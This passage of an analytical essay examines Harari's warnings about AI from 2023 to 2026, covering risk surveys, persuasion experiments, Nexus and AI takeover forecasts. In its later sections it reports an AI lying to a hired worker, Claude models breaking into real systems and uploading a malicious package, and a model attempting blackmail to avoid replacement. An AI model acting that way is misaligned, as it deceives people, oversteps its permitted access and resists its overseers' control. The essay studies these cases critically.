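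That last calculation is unfair, since most of the 4,271 never saw the question. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that an average of 96% of the people who saw a question in the 2023 round answered it. A random sample of 162 is small but usable, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. In 2022, 559 people also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

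So "half" was about right for the people who replied, but the op-ed described those people wrongly. They were conference authors, many with no connection to a leading company, and 83% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. The op-ed also used the more frightening of two similar questions. When AI Impacts asked about extinction from AI advances in general, without mentioning loss of control, the median fell to 5%. The two medians are inconsistent, because a narrower event can't be likelier than the broader one that contains it. AI Impacts noted this and attributed it to noise or to the way people reason about vivid examples.

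The next round, in October 2023, was much larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | under half |
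| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Melanie Mitchell's complaint about numbers therefore no longer has much force, nor does Weiss-Blatt's remark that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey, since one did in 2025. The doubt about who chose to reply is harder to remove. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she had ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers, and that she suspected junior people with emptier inboxes were more likely to answer. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried activists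 didn't flood the survey, but it doesn't show that estimates from people who have given the matter so little thought mean much.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which experienced forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. Of their own respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. But the survey counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so this result can't be compared with the extinction estimates.

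The aeroplane comparison misled readers more than the arithmetic did. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who agreed with some of the op-ed's general argument, called the comparison "wildly misleading" the next day. He objected that engineers estimate the risk of a crash from well-understood physics and a mass of data, while the AI figures were "just made-up numbers" (Giansiracusa, 2023). Sundin added that nobody had built the plane or even had a blueprint, and compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. Sundin's objection has weakened considerably as AI has improved, but Giansiracusa's still holds. Yet passengers have no better reason to board a plane if its engineers can't calculate the risk at all, and Harari could have argued for safety testing on that ground alone.

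### The operating system of civilisation

The op-ed mainly argued that language is the operating system of human culture, and that AI "can now hack and manipulate" it. A month later, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, Harari's essay for The Economist, set out the argument in full. It starts from his old thesis that shared fictions let strangers cooperate. Harari argues that people created human rights by telling stories and writing laws, rather than finding them in DNA, and created gods by inventing myths. More than 90% of money is now digital information, and it keeps its value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them. His examples of skilled financial storytellers are Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, all of whom were prosecuted.

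His next premise is that AI can produce the language from which people make these things. Printing presses and radios only spread what humans had thought up. AI can compose stories, laws and scriptures, at first by imitating human work and later, he expects, by going beyond it. AI can therefore reshape institutions without the things science fiction used to require. It doesn't need chips in people's brains, as in *The Matrix*, and it doesn't need a body, because people will carry out the physical part. If any shooting is necessary, Harari and colleagues wrote, AI could get humans to pull the trigger "just by telling us the right story". Nor does it need consciousness, because a person can become attached to a chatbot that feels nothing.

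Here a machine can use text alone to change the beliefs a whole society shares, whereas hacking humans required biological knowledge and data on each person.

The essay also considers how AI could use intimacy to influence individuals. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and lost his job. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but he notes that Lemoine risked a lucrative job for a chatbot's sake and asks what else such a program could induce people to do. He expects the contest for people's attention on social media to become a contest for their affection, with rival AIs befriending people to persuade them to buy products or vote for candidates. He argues that debating abortion with a bot is a waste of time, because the bot has no opinion to change but can refine its messages with every reply.

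Scripture matters to Harari because a sacred text can organise people who will never meet its author. Followers of QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, collected and interpreted anonymous online posts as if they were sacred texts. As far as Harari knew, humans had written all of those posts, but he thought a future cult might revere texts that no human wrote. He joked about this possibility in Lisbon three weeks later.

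### From words to institutions

Being able to produce language does not give control over an institution. Anybody can draft a constitution, but most drafts never take effect. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that certain sentences change the world only when the right person says them in the right setting, so a passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship's bow has not named the ship. Similarly, a banknote circulates because a central bank backs it. A law binds because a legislature passed it, so even a flawless statute written by a language model has no legal force on its own.

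Harari's best reply is QAnon, whose posts people believed even though their author held no recognised office and never appeared in public. But this example shows influence, and to turn influence into control a machine would still have to persuade all the people it needs. Harari and his co-authors give no argument for this step when they write that AI is "seizing the master key to civilization". His conclusion requires either that AI be very persuasive or that institutions let it make decisions in their name, and the essay relies on persuasion.

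In Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Pierre Lemieux found the essay more sophisticated than the usual fear of machines. He described a race between the invention of something like intelligence and the education of ordinary people, who might not learn in time to resist swindlers and tyrants. But he disagreed with Harari's proposal for an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before a company may sell it. Lemieux thought that a state in control of AI would end up "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals", and that freely shared AI was much safer.

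This is a serious objection to Harari, who had seen the same danger in nationalising data. He does not answer it in the 2023 essay. He argues only that regulation would not help autocracies overtake democracies, because unregulated AI would cause social chaos, which would benefit autocrats. Lemieux was weaker on the technology. He doubted that artificial minds could advance quickly, given the rising cost of training them, but they have advanced quickly since.

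A reader of Lemieux's post made the more practical objection that political content had never been in short supply. Lemieux replied that numbers matter, because 100 million bots arguing for one falsehood would strengthen the availability bias, people's habit of trusting whatever comes to mind easily. The reader answered, "Attention is scarce, not text," and asked where all those bots would find readers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in their reply to the pause letter, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), that the hard part of disinformation is distributing it, and that cheaper writing does little to solve that problem.

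### The 2024 election and the persuasion trials

Harari had asked readers to imagine what mass-produced political content would do to the 2024 presidential race. An early case that seemed to confirm his concern came in January 2024, when a robocall in a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The political consultant behind it received a $6 million fine.

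Assessments after the election were much less alarming. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined every case of AI use that WIRED had collected from that year's elections worldwide. Half involved no intention to deceive, and most of the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London likewise found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the US result, though it had too little data on voters' behaviour to rule out an effect. Harari forecast that by 2028 humans might no longer run the US presidential race, and that date is still two years away.

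Fake videos were a side issue in Harari's essay. He was more afraid of conversations with AI, and experiments have since shown that he had reason to be. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump, some two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In experiments the following year with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots shifted opposing voters by around ten points.

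A still larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covered 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the message had a much smaller effect. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

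These results support Harari's shift from data to language fairly well. A chatbot can change a voter's mind while knowing almost nothing about them, so the medical file and biometric bracelet of his earlier work seem unnecessary for this purpose. The results don't support his claim that intimacy is the most efficient weapon, because the chatbots persuaded people with information, some of it false. But the trials used short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, while Harari described one that a person had confided in for a year.

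The trials also recruited people to sit and listen, which a campaign can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about distribution applies here, but less strongly to the assistant that Harari called an "oracle", which people consult about everything. Because its users already give it their attention, a company that wanted to tilt its answers would have no trouble reaching them.

The same power can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

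### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The first regulation Harari proposed in The Economist would require an AI to disclose that it is an AI. If he could not tell whether he was talking to a human, he wrote, "that's the end of democracy". A California law in force since July 2019 already forbade anyone to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further and requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Legislators set August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement.

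Disclosure would stop a machine from posing as a crowd of fellow citizens, which is a real benefit, but it probably won't make the machine less convincing. Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a program and still came to believe it was sentient. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written the text, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Nearly all the readers who saw a label believed it, and their opinions moved by about the same amount whichever label they saw.

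### A more detailed set of demands

In May 2024 Harari co-authored a stricter and better-designed proposal than the pause letter. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in Science, had 25 authors, including Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died that March. They asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to set up expert regulators that could act fast, to protect whistleblowers, and to make developers of the most advanced systems show that their plans keep the risks acceptable. For exceptionally capable systems, they said, governments should be ready to license development, limit the AI's autonomy in important roles, and halt work when worrying abilities appear.

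The halt now depended on what a system could do, not on a fixed number of months or a comparison to a particular product. The paper called for requirements that tighten automatically as AI reaches set levels of ability and relax if progress slows, so that legislators would not have to reopen the debate after each release. The AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that Harari wanted was still a long way off. The University of Oxford's announcement of the paper put the FDA's annual budget at $6.7 billion and the new US AI Safety Institute's at $10 million.

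## Nexus and the case that AI is an agent, 2024 to 2026

Four months after the Science paper, Harari published *Nexus*, a history of information from the Stone Age to AI. He starts by rejecting what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that gathering more of it brings people closer to the truth and so makes them wiser as well as more powerful. He argues that humanity has gathered an enormous amount and remains as self-destructive as ever.

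Harari thinks that information always connects people or things, putting them "in formation", but only sometimes describes reality. Most people think of it as a description that can be right or wrong. Astrologers are wrong about the planets, yet couples have chosen wedding dates on their advice. A marching tune describes nothing, but it gets a thousand soldiers to move in step. Harari uses the term "information network" for any set of people, documents or machines that exchange information.

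A large network needs some truth and a great deal of order. Harari's example is the atom bomb, which he also used in a conversation with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin (The Singju Post, *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*). A state that gets the physics wrong can't make the bomb explode. But it must also persuade many thousands of people to mine uranium, guard laboratories and grow food for the physicists, and the ideology that persuades them doesn't have to be true. Fiction often persuades people better than the truth does, because a story can be as simple and flattering as its audience likes. Networks therefore tend to sacrifice truth for order, so a society can be very powerful and also deluded.

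### The witch-hunts

His best historical case is the European witch-hunts. In 1485 the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer tried to prosecute a group of women in Innsbruck. The local church authorities freed them, and the bishop told him to leave. Kramer then wrote *Malleus Maleficarum* (*The Hammer of Witches*), a manual for exposing a worldwide satanic conspiracy, and printers made it a success. Harari says the hunts that followed killed 40,000 to 50,000 people. Copernicus's 1543 book on the motion of the planets, by contrast, failed to sell out its first printing of about 400 copies. Harari concludes that the scientific revolution happened because bodies such as the Royal Society rewarded people for finding mistakes, not because the printing press spread facts.

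The dates don't fit this story neatly. Printers stopped issuing new editions of Kramer's book for about fifty years after 1520, and the worst of the killing came between roughly 1560 and 1630. In *Witch Trials* (2018), the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ blamed competition between Catholic and Protestant churches, which prosecuted witches to show worshippers how well they could protect them from the devil. But *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024), by Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao, studied when some 550 cities began holding trials. It found that new editions of Kramer's book, and trials in neighbouring cities, made a city more likely to start. Print probably helped spread the hunts, though religious conflict may better explain why they grew so deadly when they did.

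### Correcting errors

Harari uses the term "self-correcting mechanisms" for arrangements, like the Royal Society's, that help a network find and repair its own mistakes, including those of the people in charge. Elections, independent courts, a free press and scientific journals are other examples. He describes a democracy as a network with many independent centres and strong self-correcting mechanisms, and a dictatorship as one with a single centre and weak mechanisms, since nobody can safely tell the ruler that he is wrong.

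This led him to revise his 2018 warning that AI would favour dictators because they could collect all the data in one place. In *Nexus* he adds that a single centre is also a single point of failure. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what reached him, and for some years Sejanus more or less ran the empire. An AI that won the trust of one paranoid ruler could do the same, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past legislators, judges and newspapers. Democracy's advantage would shrink if these institutions all relied on models from the same two or three companies.

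AI can also disable the mechanisms themselves. Harari cites the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after consulting a computer program that rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis had the right to appeal, but the maker kept the program's method secret, so neither he nor the judges could check how it had reached its score. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016.

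Harari proposes principles to keep such correction possible. He argues that anyone who holds a person's data should use it in that person's interest, as a doctor must, and that no single body should hold all personal data. If governments and companies watch citizens more closely, he says, citizens should be able to do the same to them. Dennis Duncan, reviewing *Nexus* for The New York Times, described the heart of the book as an extended policy brief on AI. He praised that part but complained that Harari took too long to reach it. Daniel Immerwahr, a historian at Northwestern University, asked in The Atlantic whether such an apocalyptic warning would help anyone avoid the danger.

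The definition of information is the weakest part of the theory. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Luciano Floridi both make truth part of the definition. Dretske held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Harari can reply that he uses the word differently, but his own use excludes very little. A rumour that splits a village in two seems to divide people, but he can always answer that it connected the people in each half. If every possible outcome counts as connection, the definition can't explain why one network holds together and another falls apart. The trade-off between truth and order does explain something, and it doesn't depend on the definition.

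### From tool to agent

The second half of *Nexus* depends on the claim that AI is the first information technology that is an agent. A printing press can't choose which book to print, but Facebook's algorithms, Harari's main example, chose which posts to show millions of people in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company had given the algorithms the goal of increasing engagement, and they promoted a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya minority because it kept people on the site. No executive had ordered them to do this.

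Harari put the distinction most plainly in a July 2026 interview for El País, Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). He said that a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill somebody, and nuclear energy can't decide whether to light a city or destroy it, but a drone with AI could decide which building to hit. He added that AI can have new ideas, so an AI weapon could invent another weapon.

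This is in tension with Harari's 2017 remark that technology "gives us options", as trains did for communists, fascists and liberals alike. If AI makes decisions, as trains never did, it chooses some of the options itself, and the remark is reassuring only as long as people keep the important decisions for themselves. Harari has not given up the remark altogether. In Next Big Idea Club's *UNSTOPPABLE US*, an interview about his children's history book of the same name, he called AI the first technology that can take power away from people, but he also advised scepticism about technological determinism.

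He also prefers to read "AI" as "alien intelligence", because "artificial" suggests an artefact that its makers understand and control, which he thinks is less true every year. Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, summed up the book's view as "not a tool, but an alien agent". The standard illustration is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times.

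An AI with alien strengths can have alien weaknesses too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. He slowly encircled one of its groups of stones, a plan that a club player would have seen coming. The word "alien" suits chatbots less well than Go programs. Chatbots learn from an immense amount of human writing, and their conversation is often disturbing because it is so familiar.

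### How much agency?

Harari's favourite evidence that AI is an agent was poor. In *Nexus* and many interviews, he said that GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA (a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), so it hired a human worker online and told him that it was a person with impaired vision. The story comes from a safety test before the model's release. Melanie Mitchell, in *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023), checked the testers' records and found that GPT-4 did produce the lie, but a human had suggested the service and carried out the steps on the web.

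Much better evidence arrived in September 2026 with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

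No human chose those targets or carried out the steps, so it is fair to call the models agents. But people had given them the job of breaking into computers, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models did not set themselves a goal or try to gain power. Their fault was closer to negligence, since they did their assigned job on the wrong targets and ignored signs of the mistake.

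At Davos in January 2026, Harari went further, saying that the last four years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", and that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that an intelligence that didn't evolve has no reason to share it. They are right about where animals got these drives, but an AI may resist being switched off simply because it couldn't then finish its task. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the company executive responsible was having an affair, and it attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had invented the company and deliberately left the model few other options. The result shows that a model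 can act to preserve itself under pressure, which is a serious problem even though it is less than a will to survive.

Calling AI an agent also carries a political risk, because it may obscure the decisions companies make. In Myanmar, for example, Facebook chose engagement as the algorithm's goal. Harari seems aware of this risk. In August 2026, he argued in Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* that humanity should fear American technology companies more than killer robots.

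### Davos, January 2026

In the Davos speech, Harari combined his claim that AI is an agent with his older idea that language is civilisation's operating system. If thinking means putting words in order, he said, AI already does it better than many people, so "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". He gave law, books and religion as examples. Judaism grants ultimate authority to words in books, and an AI can remember all of those books, which no rabbi can do. He asked what happens to such a religion when its greatest expert is a machine.

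Jewish tradition has its own answer in a passage of the Talmud where Rabbi Eliezer wins a legal dispute on the merits and a voice from heaven confirms that he is right. The other rabbis overrule him anyway, because the Torah "is not in heaven" and the majority decides. Knowing the text best, even with God's endorsement, did not give him authority over it. Likewise, being the cleverest barrister in a courtroom doesn't give someone the power to decide the case.

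Harari did leave the feelings that people can't put into words out of AI's reach, and he said there was "zero evidence" that AIs feel anything. Religions have always argued over the letter and the spirit, and he expects that argument to become one between AIs, the new masters of words, and humans. In his view, humans will keep a place only if they value what can't be put into words.

His host, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, objected that people still watch the Olympics although cars are faster than sprinters, and might likewise go on valuing human authors. Harari asked her to choose between a human financial adviser with a moving life story and an AI with better advice. Each was right about a different kind of work, because people buy advice for its results but go to a race, and perhaps to a poetry reading, because of who is taking part.

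In the speech, before Tracey's questions, Harari had told the leaders to think of AIs as immigrants. Millions of them, he said, would arrive at the speed of light without visas, take jobs and change the culture, and they would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. In the discussion afterwards, he compared leaders who want AI to fight their wars to Vortigern, the British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost the country to them, a story Harari acknowledged might be a myth. He ended the speech by asking every state whether it would recognise AIs as legal persons. That status could let them hold property, file lawsuits and run businesses, according to a summary of the session by Digital Watch, a digital policy website. He had raised this possibility in *Homo Deus*, but now he wanted a decision. He said bots had already operated as persons on social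 media for a decade, and in another ten years it would be too late to decide whether AIs should do so in markets, courts and churches.

States can refuse to grant AI legal personhood, as Idaho did by law in 2022 and Utah in 2024, but refusing may not be enough. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that under some American company law a person could set up a firm, write an agreement that puts software in charge of it, and then resign, leaving a company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow it. If Bayern is right, an AI could get most of the powers of a person without any legislature voting to grant them, and legislators would do better to require a responsible human behind every company than to argue about the word "person".

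### Ten years

In August 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Harari about forecasts that Elon Musk had just given her. ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026) printed much of the interview in Russian. Harari agreed that AI would take over within ten years if the race kept accelerating. He denied that this was inevitable, because people were still in control and could decide what to do next. He thought talk of inevitability let the people leading the race avoid responsibility for it, and he mocked Musk, the richest man in the world, for posing as powerless. He also found it absurd that Musk predicted an AI takeover in ten years but worried about a civil war over immigration in twenty.

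Harari used finance to show how people might lose control without a conflict. Few people understand the bond market even now, and AI handles that sort of mathematics easily. In his account, people will hand it more decisions and it will invent instruments that nobody can follow, until humans understand money about as well as cows understand the share prices that govern their lives. In a crash, advisers would tell a president that the AI recommends some action and that nobody knows why. The American bank's unexplained loan refusal of 2017 raised the same problem on a smaller scale. In November 2026, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), he and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, discussed whether far greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to grasp.

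Harari said that trust was already moving from people to machines, and gave cryptocurrency as proof, calling it essentially money made by AI. That is wrong by his own definition of AI, because Bitcoin runs on fixed rules that people wrote and doesn't make decisions or invent anything. His other example, people who distrust editors but accept whatever a social media feed shows them, is much better.

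Harari wanted voters to press candidates on AI before the American midterm elections. According to cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), he asked for an immediate ban on legal personhood for AI and on AIs that pose as humans, and he wanted politicians to say how they would keep companies from selling AI companions to children. He warned that humanity might already have crossed critical thresholds by 2028.

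On 5 October, at a London event with Harari, the Nobel-winning journalist Maria Ressa asked him how much time was left to act. He answered, "Nobody has any idea," according to an edited extract in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). This is compatible with his ten-year figure, which was a projection of present trends, because his answer to Ressa was about when the chance to change those trends will end. But if he has no idea when that will happen, he should not put much weight on the ten-year figure either.

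### Chickens, babies and parasites

Harari gave Ressa a general reason to think superior intelligence would bring control. He said there is "no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one" in history or in evolution, and that chickens don't control humans.

Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who signed the Science paper with him, had given the example of a mother and her baby at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. The baby can't reason with its mother or force her to do anything, but its crying gets her out of bed at three in the morning because evolution has made her care. Hinton proposed building something like a maternal instinct into AI. Parasites are a more sinister example. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled organism with no brain, makes infected rats less afraid of cats, in which it needs to breed, and the rabies virus can make a placid dog bite.

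So the claim is false as he put it. A weaker version is still true, because in each of these cases control works through one narrow channel that evolution took a very long time to build. The baby gets milk and attention but has no say in where the family lives. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a dependable maternal instinct, and an AI that could rewrite itself might remove it.

Human history has many milder examples. Stalin's police chief Lavrenty Beria ran the Soviet bomb project and could give orders to physicists far better at physics than he was because he had prisons and a network of informers. Harari's theory ought to have led him to this point. If human power comes from cooperation in huge numbers, as he has argued since *Sapiens*, then the power of AIs depends on whether they can organise themselves, and get people to work for them, better than people can organise to stop them.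 The Anglo-Saxons in his story, who were no cleverer than the Britons, prevailed because they were armed and united and the Britons had let them in.

### Stopping the race

Ressa also asked whether AI development should stop or pause. Harari replied that "this is obviously not what we advocate", because AI can do much good in medicine and transport. He wanted an end to the race to superintelligence, which he called "ideological, almost religious".

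That is consistent with the open letter of 2023, which asked for a six-month pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and stated, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Nor had he softened in between. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition with no end date. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* names Harari among those who signed.

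Harari did change where he draws the line. In 2023 he drew it just above the best model on the market, and by 2025 he had moved it to a kind of system that did not yet exist. In principle this leaves companies free to build a great deal that the letter would have stopped, but the difference may be small in practice. Companies develop general models, and the same training that makes a model better at diagnosis also makes it better at writing software and doing AI research, so nobody can say at which model useful work ends and the race begins. In London Harari recommended "using existing AIs" for beneficial purposes. If he meant that literally, he was recommending a pause, because no laboratory would train a stronger model.

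The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports Harari's warning, made on signing, that superintelligence could destroy the "operating system of human civilization". In the same comment he urged people to build controllable AI tools instead. Yet at Davos three months later he called it a big mistake to think that people can just use these systems as tools. The two statements can be reconciled if he wants companies to build tools but, in his view, they are building agents. A regulator would then need a test to distinguish tools from agents, and Harari has not proposed one.
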